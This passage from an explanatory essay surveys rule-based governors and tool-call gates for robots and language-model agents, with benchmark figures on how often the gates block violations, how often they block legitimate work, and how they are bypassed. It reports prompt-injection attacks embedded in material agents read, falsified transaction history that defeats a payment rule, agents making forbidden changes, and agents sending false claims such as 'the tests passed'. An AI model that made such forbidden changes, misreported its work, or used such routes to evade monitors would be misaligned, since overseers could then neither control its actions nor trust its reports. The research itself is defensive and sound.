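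GenEth begins with a principle so general that it fits every example, right or wrong. It then raises the minimum score for each duty until no wrong preference fits, and adds another clause if this excludes a right one. The technique is a form of inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from examples. After six cases, GenEth had learned that one option is preferable to another if at least one of these is true:

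1. It is better for staying in lane.
2. It is better for preventing a collision.
3. It is better for preventing imminent harm.
4. It is better for keeping to the speed limit, and at most one point worse for preventing imminent harm.
5. It is at most one point worse for each of staying in lane, autonomy, the speed limit and preventing imminent harm.

Because of the fourth clause, the car stops an ordinary speeder but not someone who is rushing a passenger to the hospital. People can look for mistakes by reading the clauses, which do contain one. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a child. Taking control is preferable under the first clause because it would keep the car in its lane, but leaving the driver alone is preferable under the third because it would protect the child. The principle therefore ranks each option above the other. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six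 cases are too few to cover every interaction. If an ethicist entered the swerve as a seventh, GenEth would have to tighten the first clause.

The test of GenEth had 28 questions from four fields, including search and rescue and reminding patients to take medication. Five ethicists answered them, and 123 of their 140 answers matched the program's. This result is less impressive because 60% of the questions were cases that GenEth had learned from, and one of the ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed on 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. Still, a majority of the ethicists agreed with GenEth on every question.

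A later version ran the care robot whose principle divided the options into 13 regions. That is long for a principle, but a person can still read it region by region, and GenEth can trace each clause back to the cases that produced it. Once people have checked the clauses, they no longer have to trust the program that learned them, and the principle can go into the rule set like any other. A learned predicate can't be inspected in advance this way, because the model itself runs every time the robot proposes an action and nobody can read it.

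GenEth still needs predicates, or at least scores. Anderson and Anderson rely on other components to find the current score for each duty. In the hospital case, the evidence was that the driver had set the navigation system for a hospital, which a nurse who was late for work would also have done.

### A governor that is nearly all model

The robot-arm governor from 2026 takes learning much further. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* describes a system that receives a written description of a task and decides whether the arm should carry it out. The learned part is DistilBERT, a small language model with about 66 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The researchers trained it further on ETHICS, a collection of short descriptions of behavior with labels for whether each is morally acceptable. It returns a probability p that the task is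 unsafe, and the governor converts this into a risk score:

R = 0.6p + 0.2 × (uncertainty) + 0.2 × (variance).

Uncertainty is 1 minus the probability of the more likely label, and variance measures how far apart the two labels' probabilities are. The symbolic part of the governor is a single comparison of R with a threshold. If R is below the threshold, the arm performs the task; otherwise, it moves to a safe position.

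With only two labels, the uncertainty and variance terms depend on p alone, and under the formula R rises whenever p does. A threshold for R is therefore equivalent to a threshold for p, and the two terms can never change which of two tasks counts as riskier.

On 2,782 held-out descriptions, the model was right about 73% of the time. It correctly accepted 1,173 and correctly flagged 866, but it also flagged 324 acceptable ones and missed 419 unacceptable ones, about a third of those it should have flagged. The paper presents the governor as a conservative safety filter, which is hard to reconcile with that miss rate.

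The training curves suggest that this is because the model largely memorized its training examples. During training, the error measure fell from 0.62 to below 0.05 on those examples but rose from 0.55 to nearly 1.75 on the held-out ones. A model that always answered "50%" would get about 0.69, so the trained model was often confidently wrong about new examples.

These descriptions were about everyday conduct, not robot arms. The arm trials used written descriptions of simulated tasks. The paper reports that tasks involving possible physical harm consistently got high scores, but it gives no counts. The governor has no camera or distance sensor, so it can't account for a person standing next to the arm if the description leaves that person out.

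The paper lists among its contributions formal conditions that ensure the robot meets its obligations, but it derives none and leaves a formal analysis of stability to future work. An engineer could easily prove that the arm moves to its safe position whenever R reaches the threshold. This proof would have the same conditional form as the arbiter's, but its only predicate would be "this task is unethical", and it would not show that the model applies that predicate correctly, which is what needs to be verified. The symbolic part is tiny because nearly all of the evaluation happens in the model.

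### What verifiers can prove about a neural network

Engineers can also try to verify the model itself. A neural network is a long series of simple calculations, and a verifier can follow a range of inputs through them at once. If a neuron computes max(0, x − y), where x is between 0.4 and 0.6 and y is between 0.1 and 0.2, its output must be between 0.2 and 0.5. The verifier carries such bounds forward to the last layer. If they show that the right label always scores highest, the network gives that label for every input in the range. If the bounds are too loose to show whether it does, the verifier can split the range and try each part, but the number of parts may grow exponentially.

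Researchers compare these programs in an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams took part that year. The next year there were eleven, with thirteen programs. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, found that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. These are its results for four kinds of network:

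| Network | Parameters | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | about 4,000 | Does the label survive paraphrasing? | 418 proved, 662 disproved |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Does the advice meet ten stated properties? | 139 proved, 47 disproved |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Does the label survive tiny changes to every pixel? | 123 of 200 proved |
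| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Does the label survive changes to one or more pixels? | 18 of 18 proved |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The verifier succeeded every time with the largest network but failed on more than a third of the problems for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. The comparison slightly overstates how hard transformers are to verify, because the people who set those problems had removed the easy ones. But transformers contain more complicated operations than older image classifiers, and language models are transformers too. One of them, DistilBERT, has nearly 900 times as many parameters as the larger transformer in the table.

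The verifiers are also complicated programs that can be wrong. One gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, another gave 58, and even the winner gave one. A program called ACT gave ten such answers, all on other problems, while reporting proofs for all 200 transformer problems. Because the transformer problems contain few known counterexamples, the competition could not easily expose a false proof among them.

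The sentence classifiers are the closest to what a governor needs. One recognizes when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human, and the other deals with medical questions. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which the classifier then labels. For each problem, the researchers paraphrased a sentence in several ways, drew the smallest 30-dimensional box around the results, and asked whether every point in the box gets the right label. The winner settled all 1,080 problems and found that in 61% of them, at least one point in the box gets the wrong label.

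Even a positive answer covers only the classifier's 4,000 parameters, not the much larger language model that produces the 30 numbers. *NLP Verification* (2024) also warns that a verified box may contain sentences that mean something else, and calls this mismatch between geometric shape and meaning the embedding gap. A box around "she has fallen and can't get up" might include "she has fallen and got up again", and the proof would then guarantee the wrong label for the second sentence.

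A more basic obstacle for the care home is that a verifier needs a specification. The collision-avoidance networks receive five numbers with physical meanings, such as the distance to the other aircraft, so engineers can state in advance what advice is acceptable. Nobody can do the same for "emergency". The home uses a learned model because it couldn't write a definition to put in the rule set. It can still verify consistency, for instance that the model gives the same answer to small variations on an example that a person has labeled. This would help against the nephew, who might try many phrasings of one lie, but it wouldn't show that the model recognizes a kind of emergency missing from the examples.

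Researchers have mostly verified parts of language models rather than whole models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) includes proofs about the first two layers of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. The proofs concern the attention mechanism, which combines information from different words. Ladner and Althoff (2026) also worked one layer at a time in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, where they write that verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model".

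They also found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's prediction of the next word in 21% of cases. Some of those changes may be harmless. Current models are probably much steadier, but they are far larger than GPT-2, so engineers have to rely on testing to find out how steady they are. This includes models that a tool-call gate uses to judge whether an action complies with a policy.

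## How large do rule gates on language-model agents become?

In 2026 several teams built tool-call gates for language-model agents and measured both the bad actions the gates stopped and the good ones they interfered with. Their results are the best current figures on how much a governor grows as its rules become more context-sensitive. However, these gates enforce company policies and security rules rather than ethics in general. "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" is much easier to turn into a formula than any rule about a resident's privacy, so the care home would probably need a bigger governor than an airline does.

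Most of the figures come from τ²-bench, a collection of simulated customer-service jobs. The agent gets a written policy, a set of tools and a customer played by another language model. The airline version has 50 tasks that involve booking, changing or cancelling flights. Its tools don't enforce the policy, so if the agent makes a cancellation that the policy forbids, the tool carries it out and reports success. The agent passes a task only if the database ends up in the right state.

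### Four rules written by hand

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, wrote four gates for the airline as small Python functions. Each one reads the proposed call and the current database, then allows the call or rejects it with a reason. The gates block:

- cancellations that the rules on fares, timing, insurance or flown flights rule out;
- baggage changes that get the free allowance wrong or remove bags;
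- changes to the number of passengers;
- changes to any record that the agent has not looked up.

The gates raised the share of successful runs from 29.6% to 42.0% with a cheap agent, GPT-4o mini, and from 30.8% to 43.1% in a larger repetition with 750 runs in each condition. They make no model calls, so they add almost no delay. They also catch errors that nobody would otherwise notice. Without the gates, 78% of the agent's failures produced no error message and left the booking wrong.

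Reddy and colleagues then compared each veto with the benchmark's own solution to the task. The cancellation gate was right about all 161 calls it blocked, but the baggage gate was right about only 2 of 42. Both gates are short enough to audit by eye, so a gate's small size does not ensure that its vetoes are correct. When the researchers removed gates one at a time from a slightly larger set, the agent's success fell only when they removed the cancellation gate.

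The gates also let calls through when they crash, which is the kind of failure Saltzer and Schroeder warned about. Reddy and colleagues chose this to avoid extra false vetoes, but a bug in a gate can therefore cause a false permit.

A stronger agent, GPT-5.2, still attempted forbidden changes, and the same four gates raised its success rate from 61.2% to 71.6%, though Reddy and colleagues ran that experiment only once. Gates gave no benefit in the retail version of the benchmark, where the tools already enforce many of the rules. The method also works only for rules that a program can check from the tool call and the database, so it cannot check whether a customer has agreed to a price.

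### Rules compiled from the policy

Writing gates by hand takes an engineer's time for every rule. *NOMOS* describes a compiler that produces them from the policy document in four passes:

1. **Parse.** A program splits the policy into clauses.
2. **Extract.** A language model proposes rules for each clause. It does this five times, and the compiler later drops any rule that only a minority of the attempts produced.
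3. **Resolve.** A program compares each proposed rule with the list of tools and their arguments, then repairs or rejects the faulty ones.
4. **Materialize.** A program writes the surviving rules to a file, together with the sentence each came from and a record of every repair and rejection.

Each rule is a short piece of data that names a predicate, the tools it restricts and the original clause. For example, the clause about basic economy becomes a rule that blocks the flight-change tool whenever the predicate "the cabin is basic economy" is true. When the agent proposes a tool call, the gate checks the predicates against facts from tool results and the customer's messages, and ignores the agent's claims.

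The model proposed 79 rules for the airline and 53 for the retailer, of which 10 and 5 survived. Duplicates from the five attempts made up 42 of the airline proposals and 45 of the retail ones, so the survival counts make the model look worse than it was. But 29 airline proposals (37%) and 7 retail ones (13%) had faults that would have kept them from working properly. For instance, the retail policy requires the agent to authenticate each customer at the start. The model's version of this rule blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that do the authenticating. Other proposals required the customer's approval before the agent could look anything up, or relied on an argument that the tool doesn't have.

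The third pass finds these faults by comparing lists of names, without a theorem prover or another model. When its developers switched off all the checks for a separate batch of proposals, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not function.

A rule can pass all of these checks and still be the reverse of what the policy requires. A telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler produced a rule that banned payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time the policy allows them. The developers caught the error by replaying old runs of an agent that had no gate. In successful runs, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests (95.9%). The same predicate also guarded the tool that restores a suspended phone line, where it was correct and refused none of 44 calls.

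This happened during development, and the faulty rule never went live. A person comparing the rule with its clause would probably have caught the error too. As with GenEth's clauses, people who have checked the rules don't have to trust the program that proposed them.

### Fewer violations and fewer actions

To measure the gate's effect, the developers wrote two separate rule sets by hand, with 16 rules for the airline and 11 for the retailer. They applied these to runs recorded with and without the gate. The agents were Gemma 4, an open model with 26 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion.

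| Agent and setting | State-changing calls | Violations | Calls refused | Runs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, airline, no gate | 353 | 234 (66.3%) | – | 39.2% |
| Gemma, airline, gate | 116 | 3 (2.6%) | 226 | 47.6% |
| Gemma, retail, no gate | 611 | 188 (30.8%) | – | 52.4% |
| Gemma, retail, gate | 582 | 40 (6.9%) | 208 | 50.2% |
| Llama, airline, no gate | 413 | 359 (86.9%) | – | 22.8% |
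| Llama, airline, gate | 28 | 2 (7.1%) | 250 | 46.8% |

The high rates without a gate depend partly on how one reads a sentence in both policies that requires the agent to list the details of a change and get an explicit "yes" before making it. If one "yes" may cover several changes that the agent has announced together, the rate without a gate drops from 66.3% to 36.8% for airline and from 30.8% to 13.6% for retail. The gate still reduces these rates to 2.6% and 5.3%.

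With the gate, Gemma made 116 state-changing calls for the airline, down from 353 without it. An agent can avoid violations by doing nothing, so it matters whether Gemma attempted fewer changes or the gate refused them. Refusals appear to account for nearly all of the drop, since Gemma attempted 342 calls with the gate, which refused 226. The closeness of 342 to 353 is partly luck, because the runs diverged after the first refusal. Replaying the rules over the original 353 calls is a cleaner test, and the rules refuse 228 of them, leaving 125.

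Most of those refusals seem to have been correct. The hand-written rules also forbid all 228 calls, but this overstates the gate's accuracy because both rule sets forbid cabin upgrades that the airline allows for basic-economy passengers who keep the same flights. The developers had another language model review 43 of the refusals, and it classified 21 of the calls as acceptable, mostly because it let one "yes" cover several changes. The review also found at least four clear false vetoes, all of them cabin upgrades.

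The rise in task success is harder to interpret, because an agent that never changed anything could pass up to 48% of the airline tasks. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) divides the 50 tasks into 26 that require a change and 24 in which the agent should refuse. With the gate, Llama passed 46.8% of its 250 runs while making only 28 changes, so most of its improvement probably came from leaving the database alone. The gate's refusals explain only part of the drop in changes, because Llama also attempted fewer. It attempted 278 with the gate and made 413 without it.

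The retail results are better evidence that a gate can correct an agent without keeping it from acting. There, 107 of the 114 tasks require a change. Gemma made almost as many changes with the gate as without it, and its success rate stayed about the same, but its violations fell by nearly four-fifths. Of the 40 remaining violations, 21 were of two clauses that the compiler had never turned into rules.

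### What the blunt rules cost

The developers also tested their gate on AgentDojo, a security benchmark in which some of the material an agent reads contains an attacker's instructions. It comes without a policy, so they wrote one page for each of its four settings, and the compiler reduced each page to three or four rules. The most important of these lets the agent act only on targets that the user has named. For payments, it also accepts anyone in the account's transaction history. These are the results with Gemma:

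| Setting | Successful attacks, without and with the gate | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% → 0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| Team messaging | 70.5% → 0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

The rule does little harm when users say whom to pay or which hotel to book, but it severely hampers messaging, where the agent often has to act on something it finds by reading. For example, a user might ask it to summarize an article that a colleague posted and send the summary to the team. The user never gave the article's address, so the rule treats that address the same as one an attacker supplied.

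One repair to the messaging rules shows the trade-off with almost no change in the number of rules. In an earlier version, the compiler had attached a predicate about recipients to several tools that have no recipient argument, so the rule did nothing for those tools. Attacks succeeded 14.3% of the time, and the agent completed 57.1% of its ordinary tasks. After the compiler replaced the predicate with a broader one, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 14.3% of its ordinary tasks. To recover the lost tasks, the developers would need an exception for trustworthy sources and a way to identify them.

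The number of rules in this gate is a poor measure of what people must trust. The rules for the three customer-service settings use 34 predicates, and a person had to write a program to evaluate each one. The company that built the gate has published its rules but not these programs. In the AgentDojo tests, a one-line rule relied on a program that decided whether the user had asked for a change by looking for verbs like "update" and "pay". The gate blocked a user who wanted to "add" a calendar event because "add" was not among the program's verbs. In another run, it let an attacker's event into the calendar because the user had asked the agent to send an email, which counted as asking for a change.

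### A language model as the gate

A program that sees only the proposed call cannot enforce most of the airline's policy. By Kang and colleagues' count, 29 of the policy's 43 requirements depend on the conversation or on something the agent looked up earlier. They prove that a gate without this history must make mistakes. If one customer has confirmed a booking and another has not, but the agent sends the same call for both, the gate has to give the same verdict each time, and one will be wrong. Adding code to the gate can't fix this, because the call doesn't contain the missing information.

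Kang and colleagues' own gate, PolicyGuard, is a second language model. Before each state-changing call, it receives the whole conversation, the policy and a checklist for the tool being called. It marks each requirement as met or not met, then either passes the call or blocks it with advice on what to do next. With PolicyGuard, the share of airline tasks that the agent passed in all four attempts rose from 46% to 58% for GPT-5.4, from 72% to 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 48% to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

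Kang and colleagues compared PolicyGuard with ToolGuard, an earlier system that compiles a policy into Python checks. In these tests, the checks had no access to the conversation. With GPT-5.4 as the agent, ToolGuard blocked 74% of state-changing calls, while PolicyGuard blocked 44% and missed fewer of the calls the agent made in tasks it should have refused. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, ToolGuard reduced the share of reliable tasks from 72% to 58%, mainly by wrongly blocking calls. Access to the conversation made the difference. When Kang and colleagues withheld the conversation from a simpler version of PolicyGuard, the agent failed all 104 runs that required a change.

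Some requirements concern the order of steps, and a gate that waits for a state-changing tool call may check them too late or never. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), by the same team, reports that 27 of 50 telecom requirements are of this kind, compared with 2 of 43 for the airline. A telecom agent may spend a whole conversation telling a customer which phone settings to try without making any tool call that a gate would check.

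PolicyGuide therefore turns the policy into a flowchart. Before the agent answers each customer message, a language model tracks the progress of every request and gives the agent its next step. The share of tasks completed reliably, averaged over airline, retail and telecom, rose from 42% to 62%. Nearly all of the gain came from telecom (19% to 61%) and airline (46% to 62%), while retail barely changed.

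As a governor, PolicyGuide is weaker than these results suggest. It blocks an unauthorized change only once between customer messages, so if the agent ignores the advice and immediately repeats the call, the call goes through. If the verifying model fails, the agent continues without it. Of the airline tasks in which the agent should refuse, 92% were reliable with PolicyGuide and 100% with PolicyGuard.

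All four approaches have results for the 50 airline tasks. The success rates are for single attempts. The agents differ, so the improvements are only roughly comparable.

| Gate | Agent | Runs passed, without and with the gate | Model calls by the gate | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues' four gates | GPT-4o mini | 29.6% → 42.0% | None | Negligible |
| *NOMOS* | Gemma 4 | 39.2% → 47.6% | None | About 3 microseconds per decision |
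| PolicyGuard | GPT-5.4 | 64.0% → 71.0% | One per state-changing call | Runs about 74% longer, in another team's version |
| PolicyGuide | GPT-5.4 | 64.0% → 77.5% | 7.6 per task | Runs 5.8 times as long |

PolicyGuide's calls cost about 40 cents per airline task and 56 cents per telecom task, which takes 11.5 calls. The estimate of PolicyGuard's delay comes from NOMOS's developers, who built their own version of PolicyGuard to compare with their gate. Their version made 347 model calls in 250 runs, and the average run took 37.1 seconds, compared with 21.3 seconds with the NOMOS gate. The agent passed 47.2% of runs with the PolicyGuard verifier and 47.6% with the gate. When the verifier was a smaller model run locally, the agent passed 16% of tasks in all five attempts, half the share it passed with the gate's compiled rules.

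Ten rules did as well as a large language model that read every conversation, which is encouraging for small governors, at least in a domain as regular as airline bookings. But those rules rely on predicates that somebody had already programmed, and PolicyGuard needs no such programs. It interprets the policy, establishes the facts and reaches the verdict all at once, so the whole model belongs to the trusted part, and nobody can yet verify a model of that size. When customers' messages or tool results contained false claims, the share of refusal tasks handled reliably fell from 100% to between 88% and 96%, depending on the type of claim. Without PolicyGuard it was between 67% and 75%.

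### Labels that follow the data

A gate can also take account of context by remembering where data came from. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that type commands into a terminal. These agents are hard to govern because a single command can start a program that reads files, changes others and contacts a website, none of which is visible in the command.

Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds back its network requests. As the command runs, Tether records its system calls (requests to the operating system) and translates them into a sequence of abstract actions. These come in 11 types, including reading, writing, copying, deleting, uploading and gaining administrator rights. Tether checks each action against its rules. If the rules allow every action, it applies the changes to the real file system and sends the network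 requests; otherwise it discards both.

Every file has a label for how confidential it is (public, internal, sensitive or secret) and another for whether its content is trustworthy. The agent's working memory, M, has labels too. If σ(f) stands for the labels of file f, and ⊔ takes the stricter of two labels, then

- reading f changes M to M ⊔ σ(f);
- copying f to g changes σ(g) to σ(f) ⊔ (the label of g's folder).

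Suppose the agent uploads a harmless report, later copies sensitive data into the same file and tries to upload it again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows only the first, because the file's label has changed from public to sensitive. The data could pass through twenty other files first and each would be labelled sensitive, so one rule about uploading covers chains of any length. A gate that stored only a list of past actions would have to reconstruct the chain each time.

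In their experiments, Sistla and colleagues used one policy with 24 rules: 7 protect secrets, 6 protect the system, 10 prevent data from leaving, and 1 restricts administrator rights. Most exceptions are in lists that the rules refer to, such as lists of approved websites or of folders where a restriction does not apply. For example, an agent that has read confidential data normally may not write to a less confidential file, but it may do so in its own workspace. Entries are easy to add to these lists, and each one widens what the agent may do. Somebody also has to label the sensitive files at the start of each task, and the rules would not treat a file as sensitive if its label was forgotten.

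### What Tether proves and what it trusts

The policy language is part of Lean, the proof language that Cedar's developers also used. Sistla and colleagues proved four things about it, whatever labels and rules a user chooses:

- If a rule forbids an action, adding more permissive rules to the policy cannot make it allowed.
- If one policy requires another, nothing in the first can bypass the second.
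- The order in which people write the rules makes no difference.
- A forbidden action leaves the labels and the agent's privileges unchanged.

Users can also state invariants for their own policy, for example that the agent's memory never contains secret data. A proof of such an invariant covers action sequences of any length, starting from either one particular set of labels or any safe set. As with JUNO's fire property, people can keep adding exceptions as long as they repeat the proof.

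All these proofs concern abstract actions. They say nothing about whether Tether has translated a real command into the right ones. Sistla and colleagues state plainly what else a user must trust:

- the operating system's kernel;
- the layer that traces system calls;
- the driver for the disposable file system;
- the network proxy;
- the program that infers abstract actions;
- Lean's proof checker, compiler and runtime.

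A modern kernel is far larger than the operating system that Anderson judged too big to analyze completely, but any gate on an ordinary computer depends on the kernel, whether or not its developers say so. Tether itself adds the tracing layer, the disposable file system, the proxy and the inference program. It needs them because its rules refer to what a command actually does.

The inference program is the most delicate of these, because if it misses a copy, the copy goes unlabeled and the data may leave. Sistla and colleagues tested the program instead of proving it correct. They generated random chains of file operations, carried out each chain by randomly chosen means and checked whether Tether reached the same verdict as it would for the intended chain. When the program cannot determine whether data was copied, it assumes that it was, which causes some false vetoes by design. For example,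 if a script reads one file and then writes another, the program treats the second as containing data from the first, even if the script wrote only the date.

Tether produced surprisingly few false vetoes. On two collections of software-engineering tasks, some with a harmful side task, it blocked every harmful run it could trace and wrongly blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of the harmless ones. These figures leave out runs that involved background services or databases, which Tether does not trace in detail, and harmful actions that break no data-flow rule. An operator can set Tether to block untraced activity, but that would presumably add false vetoes.

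### When the history is false

Besides labels, a gate can use a log of past events as memory, and its rules can refer to that log directly, as in "the agent may delete a file only if somebody approved it earlier". In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) wrote such rules in a temporal logic that can refer to particular people, objects and lengths of time. They applied the rules to recorded runs from existing benchmarks, so their figures show when a rule would have raised an alarm, but not how an agent would have reacted to a veto.

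A first set of five general rules each required approval before a certain kind of risky action, such as deleting, paying or sending data out. The rules caught 70.1% of successful attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo, but also raised an alarm in 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%), which would be intolerable in practice. The false alarms came from the benchmark's design, not the rules' logic. In AgentDojo the user sends only one message, at the start, so there are no later approvals to find, and a rule against paying without approval prohibits every payment. In an older customer-service benchmark, where the user can reply, Kekatos and colleagues found approval before a change in 52.5% of 1,980 runs.

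Rules that could use real history did better. One banking rule raises an alarm only if the agent pays someone who doesn't appear in the account's earlier records. Compared with an alarm for every payment, it cut false alarms from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, but it also caught fewer successful attacks, 70% instead of 79%. There were only 25 harmless banking runs, but the pattern held across 700 pooled from many models. Tests on event logs that the researchers wrote themselves showed that a rule can also take account of time. If consent to export data lasts 24 hours, the same export is acceptable after 12 hours but a violation after 48. This would be a natural way for a care home to handle an old consent form.

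The banking rule depends on the record being true, and an attacker may be able to influence what goes into it. When Kekatos and colleagues added false history to the runs that the rule had flagged, it stopped flagging 94% of them. A similar rule about email recipients failed in 99%. The NOMOS gate also accepts payments to anyone in the transaction history, and its developers acknowledge the same danger.

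Kekatos and colleagues countered the falsification they tested with a stricter rule, which counts a payee as known only if a lookup by the agent itself returned the name. None of the false entries had any effect under this rule, and it caught as many attacks as before with no extra false alarms. The rule would not help if an attacker controlled the source that the agent consults.

A better rule engine would not have helped either. The researchers ran their general rules on another collection of 483 attacks using four different engines, one of which has a machine-checked proof of correctness, and all four raised the same 347 alarms. Ordinary testing would also have missed the weakness in the banking rule, because the original rule and the stricter one gave identical results on unfalsified records.

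## Can the growing part be moved outside the trusted part?

A gate that itself determines whether an exception applies must include everything it needs to make that decision. Tether needed a system for tracing commands, and PolicyGuard needed a whole language model. An engineer who wants to allow exceptions without adding so much to the trusted part could make the agent prove that it qualifies for one, limit what later rules can do, narrow the robot's job, or ask a person.

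### Making the requester prove its case

Suppose a court orders the care home to release some of a resident's notes. The governor could find the order, read it and work out which notes it covers. Or the governor could block the disclosure until the robot presents the order and an argument that the order covers these notes, and then check only the argument. The robot's own software could be huge and full of bugs, because a bad argument would fail the check.

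*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) develops this division of labor for computers that run programs from strangers. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only certain parts of memory. A programmer sends a program together with a mathematical proof that it obeys the policy. The computer works out the exact statement that must be proved and checks each step of the proof. If someone alters both the program and the proof and they still pass, the altered program also obeys the policy. The owner has to trust only the checking program and the policy.

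Appel and Felten (1999), in *Proof-Carrying Authentication*, applied the idea to requests for access. In their example, Alice wants to read a file on Bob's server. Bob's server has three assumptions: Charlie is a reliable source on whose digital key is whose, a particular key belongs to Charlie, and Alice may read the file. Alice sends a request signed with her key, Charlie's signed certificate that the key is hers, and a proof that Bob's assumptions now entitle her to the file. (Researchers later used the name "proof-carrying authorization", as Bauer, Schneider and Felten, in *A General and Flexible Access-Control System for the Web*, did when they extended the method to websites.)

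The trusted part of such a system can be small. Appel and Felten's logic takes 46 lines, plus about a dozen for arithmetic, and the proof-checking algorithm takes 1,540. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2002) describes a system for proof-carrying code with fewer than 2,700 trusted lines, including the safety policy.

The proof checker doesn't have to grow with the rules. Earlier systems added new rules of inference for each application, and their users had to trust every one. In Appel and Felten's system, a new rule comes with a proof from the basic rules, which the same checker can verify. The logic can also be richer than those of SPINdle or Cedar. No program can find a proof of every true statement in it, but checking a finished proof is easy.

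In the care home, this would work well for court orders and consent forms. A court, a hospital or a resident could sign a statement with a digital key, and the robot would attach the statement to its request. Each new exception would add a line to the home's assumptions, such as "this court can authorize disclosures", and a key for the home to keep up to date. The trusted part would still grow, but much more slowly than if the governor had to read court orders.

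Evidence from the requester is less useful for showing that an exception does *not* apply. Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, tested a protocol in which AI agents must support claims such as "the tests passed" or "a person approved this refund" with records from a log they can't alter. The receiving program accepted only 10 of 712 false messages, and in all 10 the records were genuine but out of date. For example, a program passed its tests, then failed them after somebody changed it, and the sender cited the earlier pass. Because the sender chooses which records to include, the records can show that something happened but not that nothing has happened since.

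A son who wants his mother's records could likewise present her old consent form and leave out her later decision to bar him. People who want an exception have good reason to present evidence for it but not against it, so the home can leave them to prove the exception but must check for counter-exceptions itself. As a partial remedy, Appel and Felten suggest that whoever issues the permissions regularly sign a complete list of those they have revoked. A requester can then prove that a permission is not on the latest list. If the home issued a list every hour, a withdrawn consent could remain usable for up to an hour.

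An emergency is harder still, because no authority signs a certificate when one begins. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) face the same difficulty in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, a recent version of the method for language-model agents. In their example, a travel agency's agent arranges a family's trip. It may commit at most 2,000 euros, send the family's passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. Each tool call must come with a proof that it keeps to these terms for any behavior that a model of the tool allows. If the agent tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency a commission, no valid proof exists and the booking doesn't go through.

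The ratings come from an "expert", a language model with a fixed prompt, and both parties agree in advance to treat its verdict as true. The agent can't ask again for a better rating, because the system records the first answer. But a proof that the expert gave a hotel 8 out of 10 doesn't show that the hotel is good, and Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that a hotel could write its description to win a favorable rating. If the care home appointed an expert on emergencies, its small checker would confirm only which conclusion the expert had reached. Residents would still have to trust the expert, the models of the tools, and the software that keeps the agent from acting without a proof.

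### Letting any denial win

The home could also protect its most important rules by allowing later rules to block actions but never to release them, as with the model that detects distress. A single denial would then be enough to block an action, regardless of the other rules. Cedar's "forbid" policies work this way, and Sistla and colleagues proved the equivalent for Tether.

This makes auditing much easier. Once auditors have checked the core rules, they don't have to read later ones to know that the core still holds. A family could add rules about their mother and a doctor could add rules about a ward, and neither could weaken a core rule against selling residents' records. Mistakes in the added rules would cause only false vetoes.

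The same property makes it impossible to add an exception as a separate rule. If a core rule forbids disclosing health information, no later rule can let the robot answer the ambulance crew. In Cedar, the exception has to go into the core rule's "unless" condition, which *AutoCedar* (2026) describes, so somebody must edit an audited rule and then audit it again.

An engineer might try to avoid this by writing "unless an approved exception applies" into the core rule and keeping the exceptions in a separate list. The rule would then never change, but people would have to audit the list as carefully as the rule, because every entry could permit an action that the rule would otherwise block. Letting any denial win is therefore best for prohibitions that nobody expects to relax. The rule on selling records is probably one of these, but the rule on disclosing health information clearly isn't.

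The argument also depends on every rule running. Reddy and colleagues' governor, for example, lets calls through when a gate crashes, so it can lose a prohibition even though nobody has changed the rules.

### Missions small enough to test completely

The care home's rule needs many exceptions because its robot deals with many people and situations. A robot that only carried laundry would need fewer, since it would never have to decide what to tell a grandson about nuts.

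Brutzman, Davis and colleagues (2013), in *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles*, took this approach to underwater vehicles at the Naval Postgraduate School in California. Their example mission has five tasks:

1. Search area A. After a success, go to task 2; after a failure, go to task 3.
2. Take a sample from area A. After a success, go to task 3; after a failure, go to task 5.
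3. Search area B, then go to task 4 whatever the result.
4. Meet another vehicle in area C, then go to task 5 whatever the result.
5. Return to the recovery position.

Every task either succeeds or fails, and the mission never returns to an earlier task, so it can unfold in only 18 ways: 8 if both the first search and the sampling succeed, 2 if the sampling fails, and 8 if the first search fails. Before launch, a tester can play through all 18 at a keyboard. The program prints an order, such as "Search Area A!", the tester types whether the task succeeded, and the program prints the next order. A mission specialist can then approve the orders and accept legal responsibility for any errors in them.

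Ethical rules don't have to add any cases. Before each task, the program checks whether the vehicle can carry it out ethically, for example whether the vehicle is clear of a hazardous area. If not, the program treats the task as failed, and the mission continues along one of the 18 paths.

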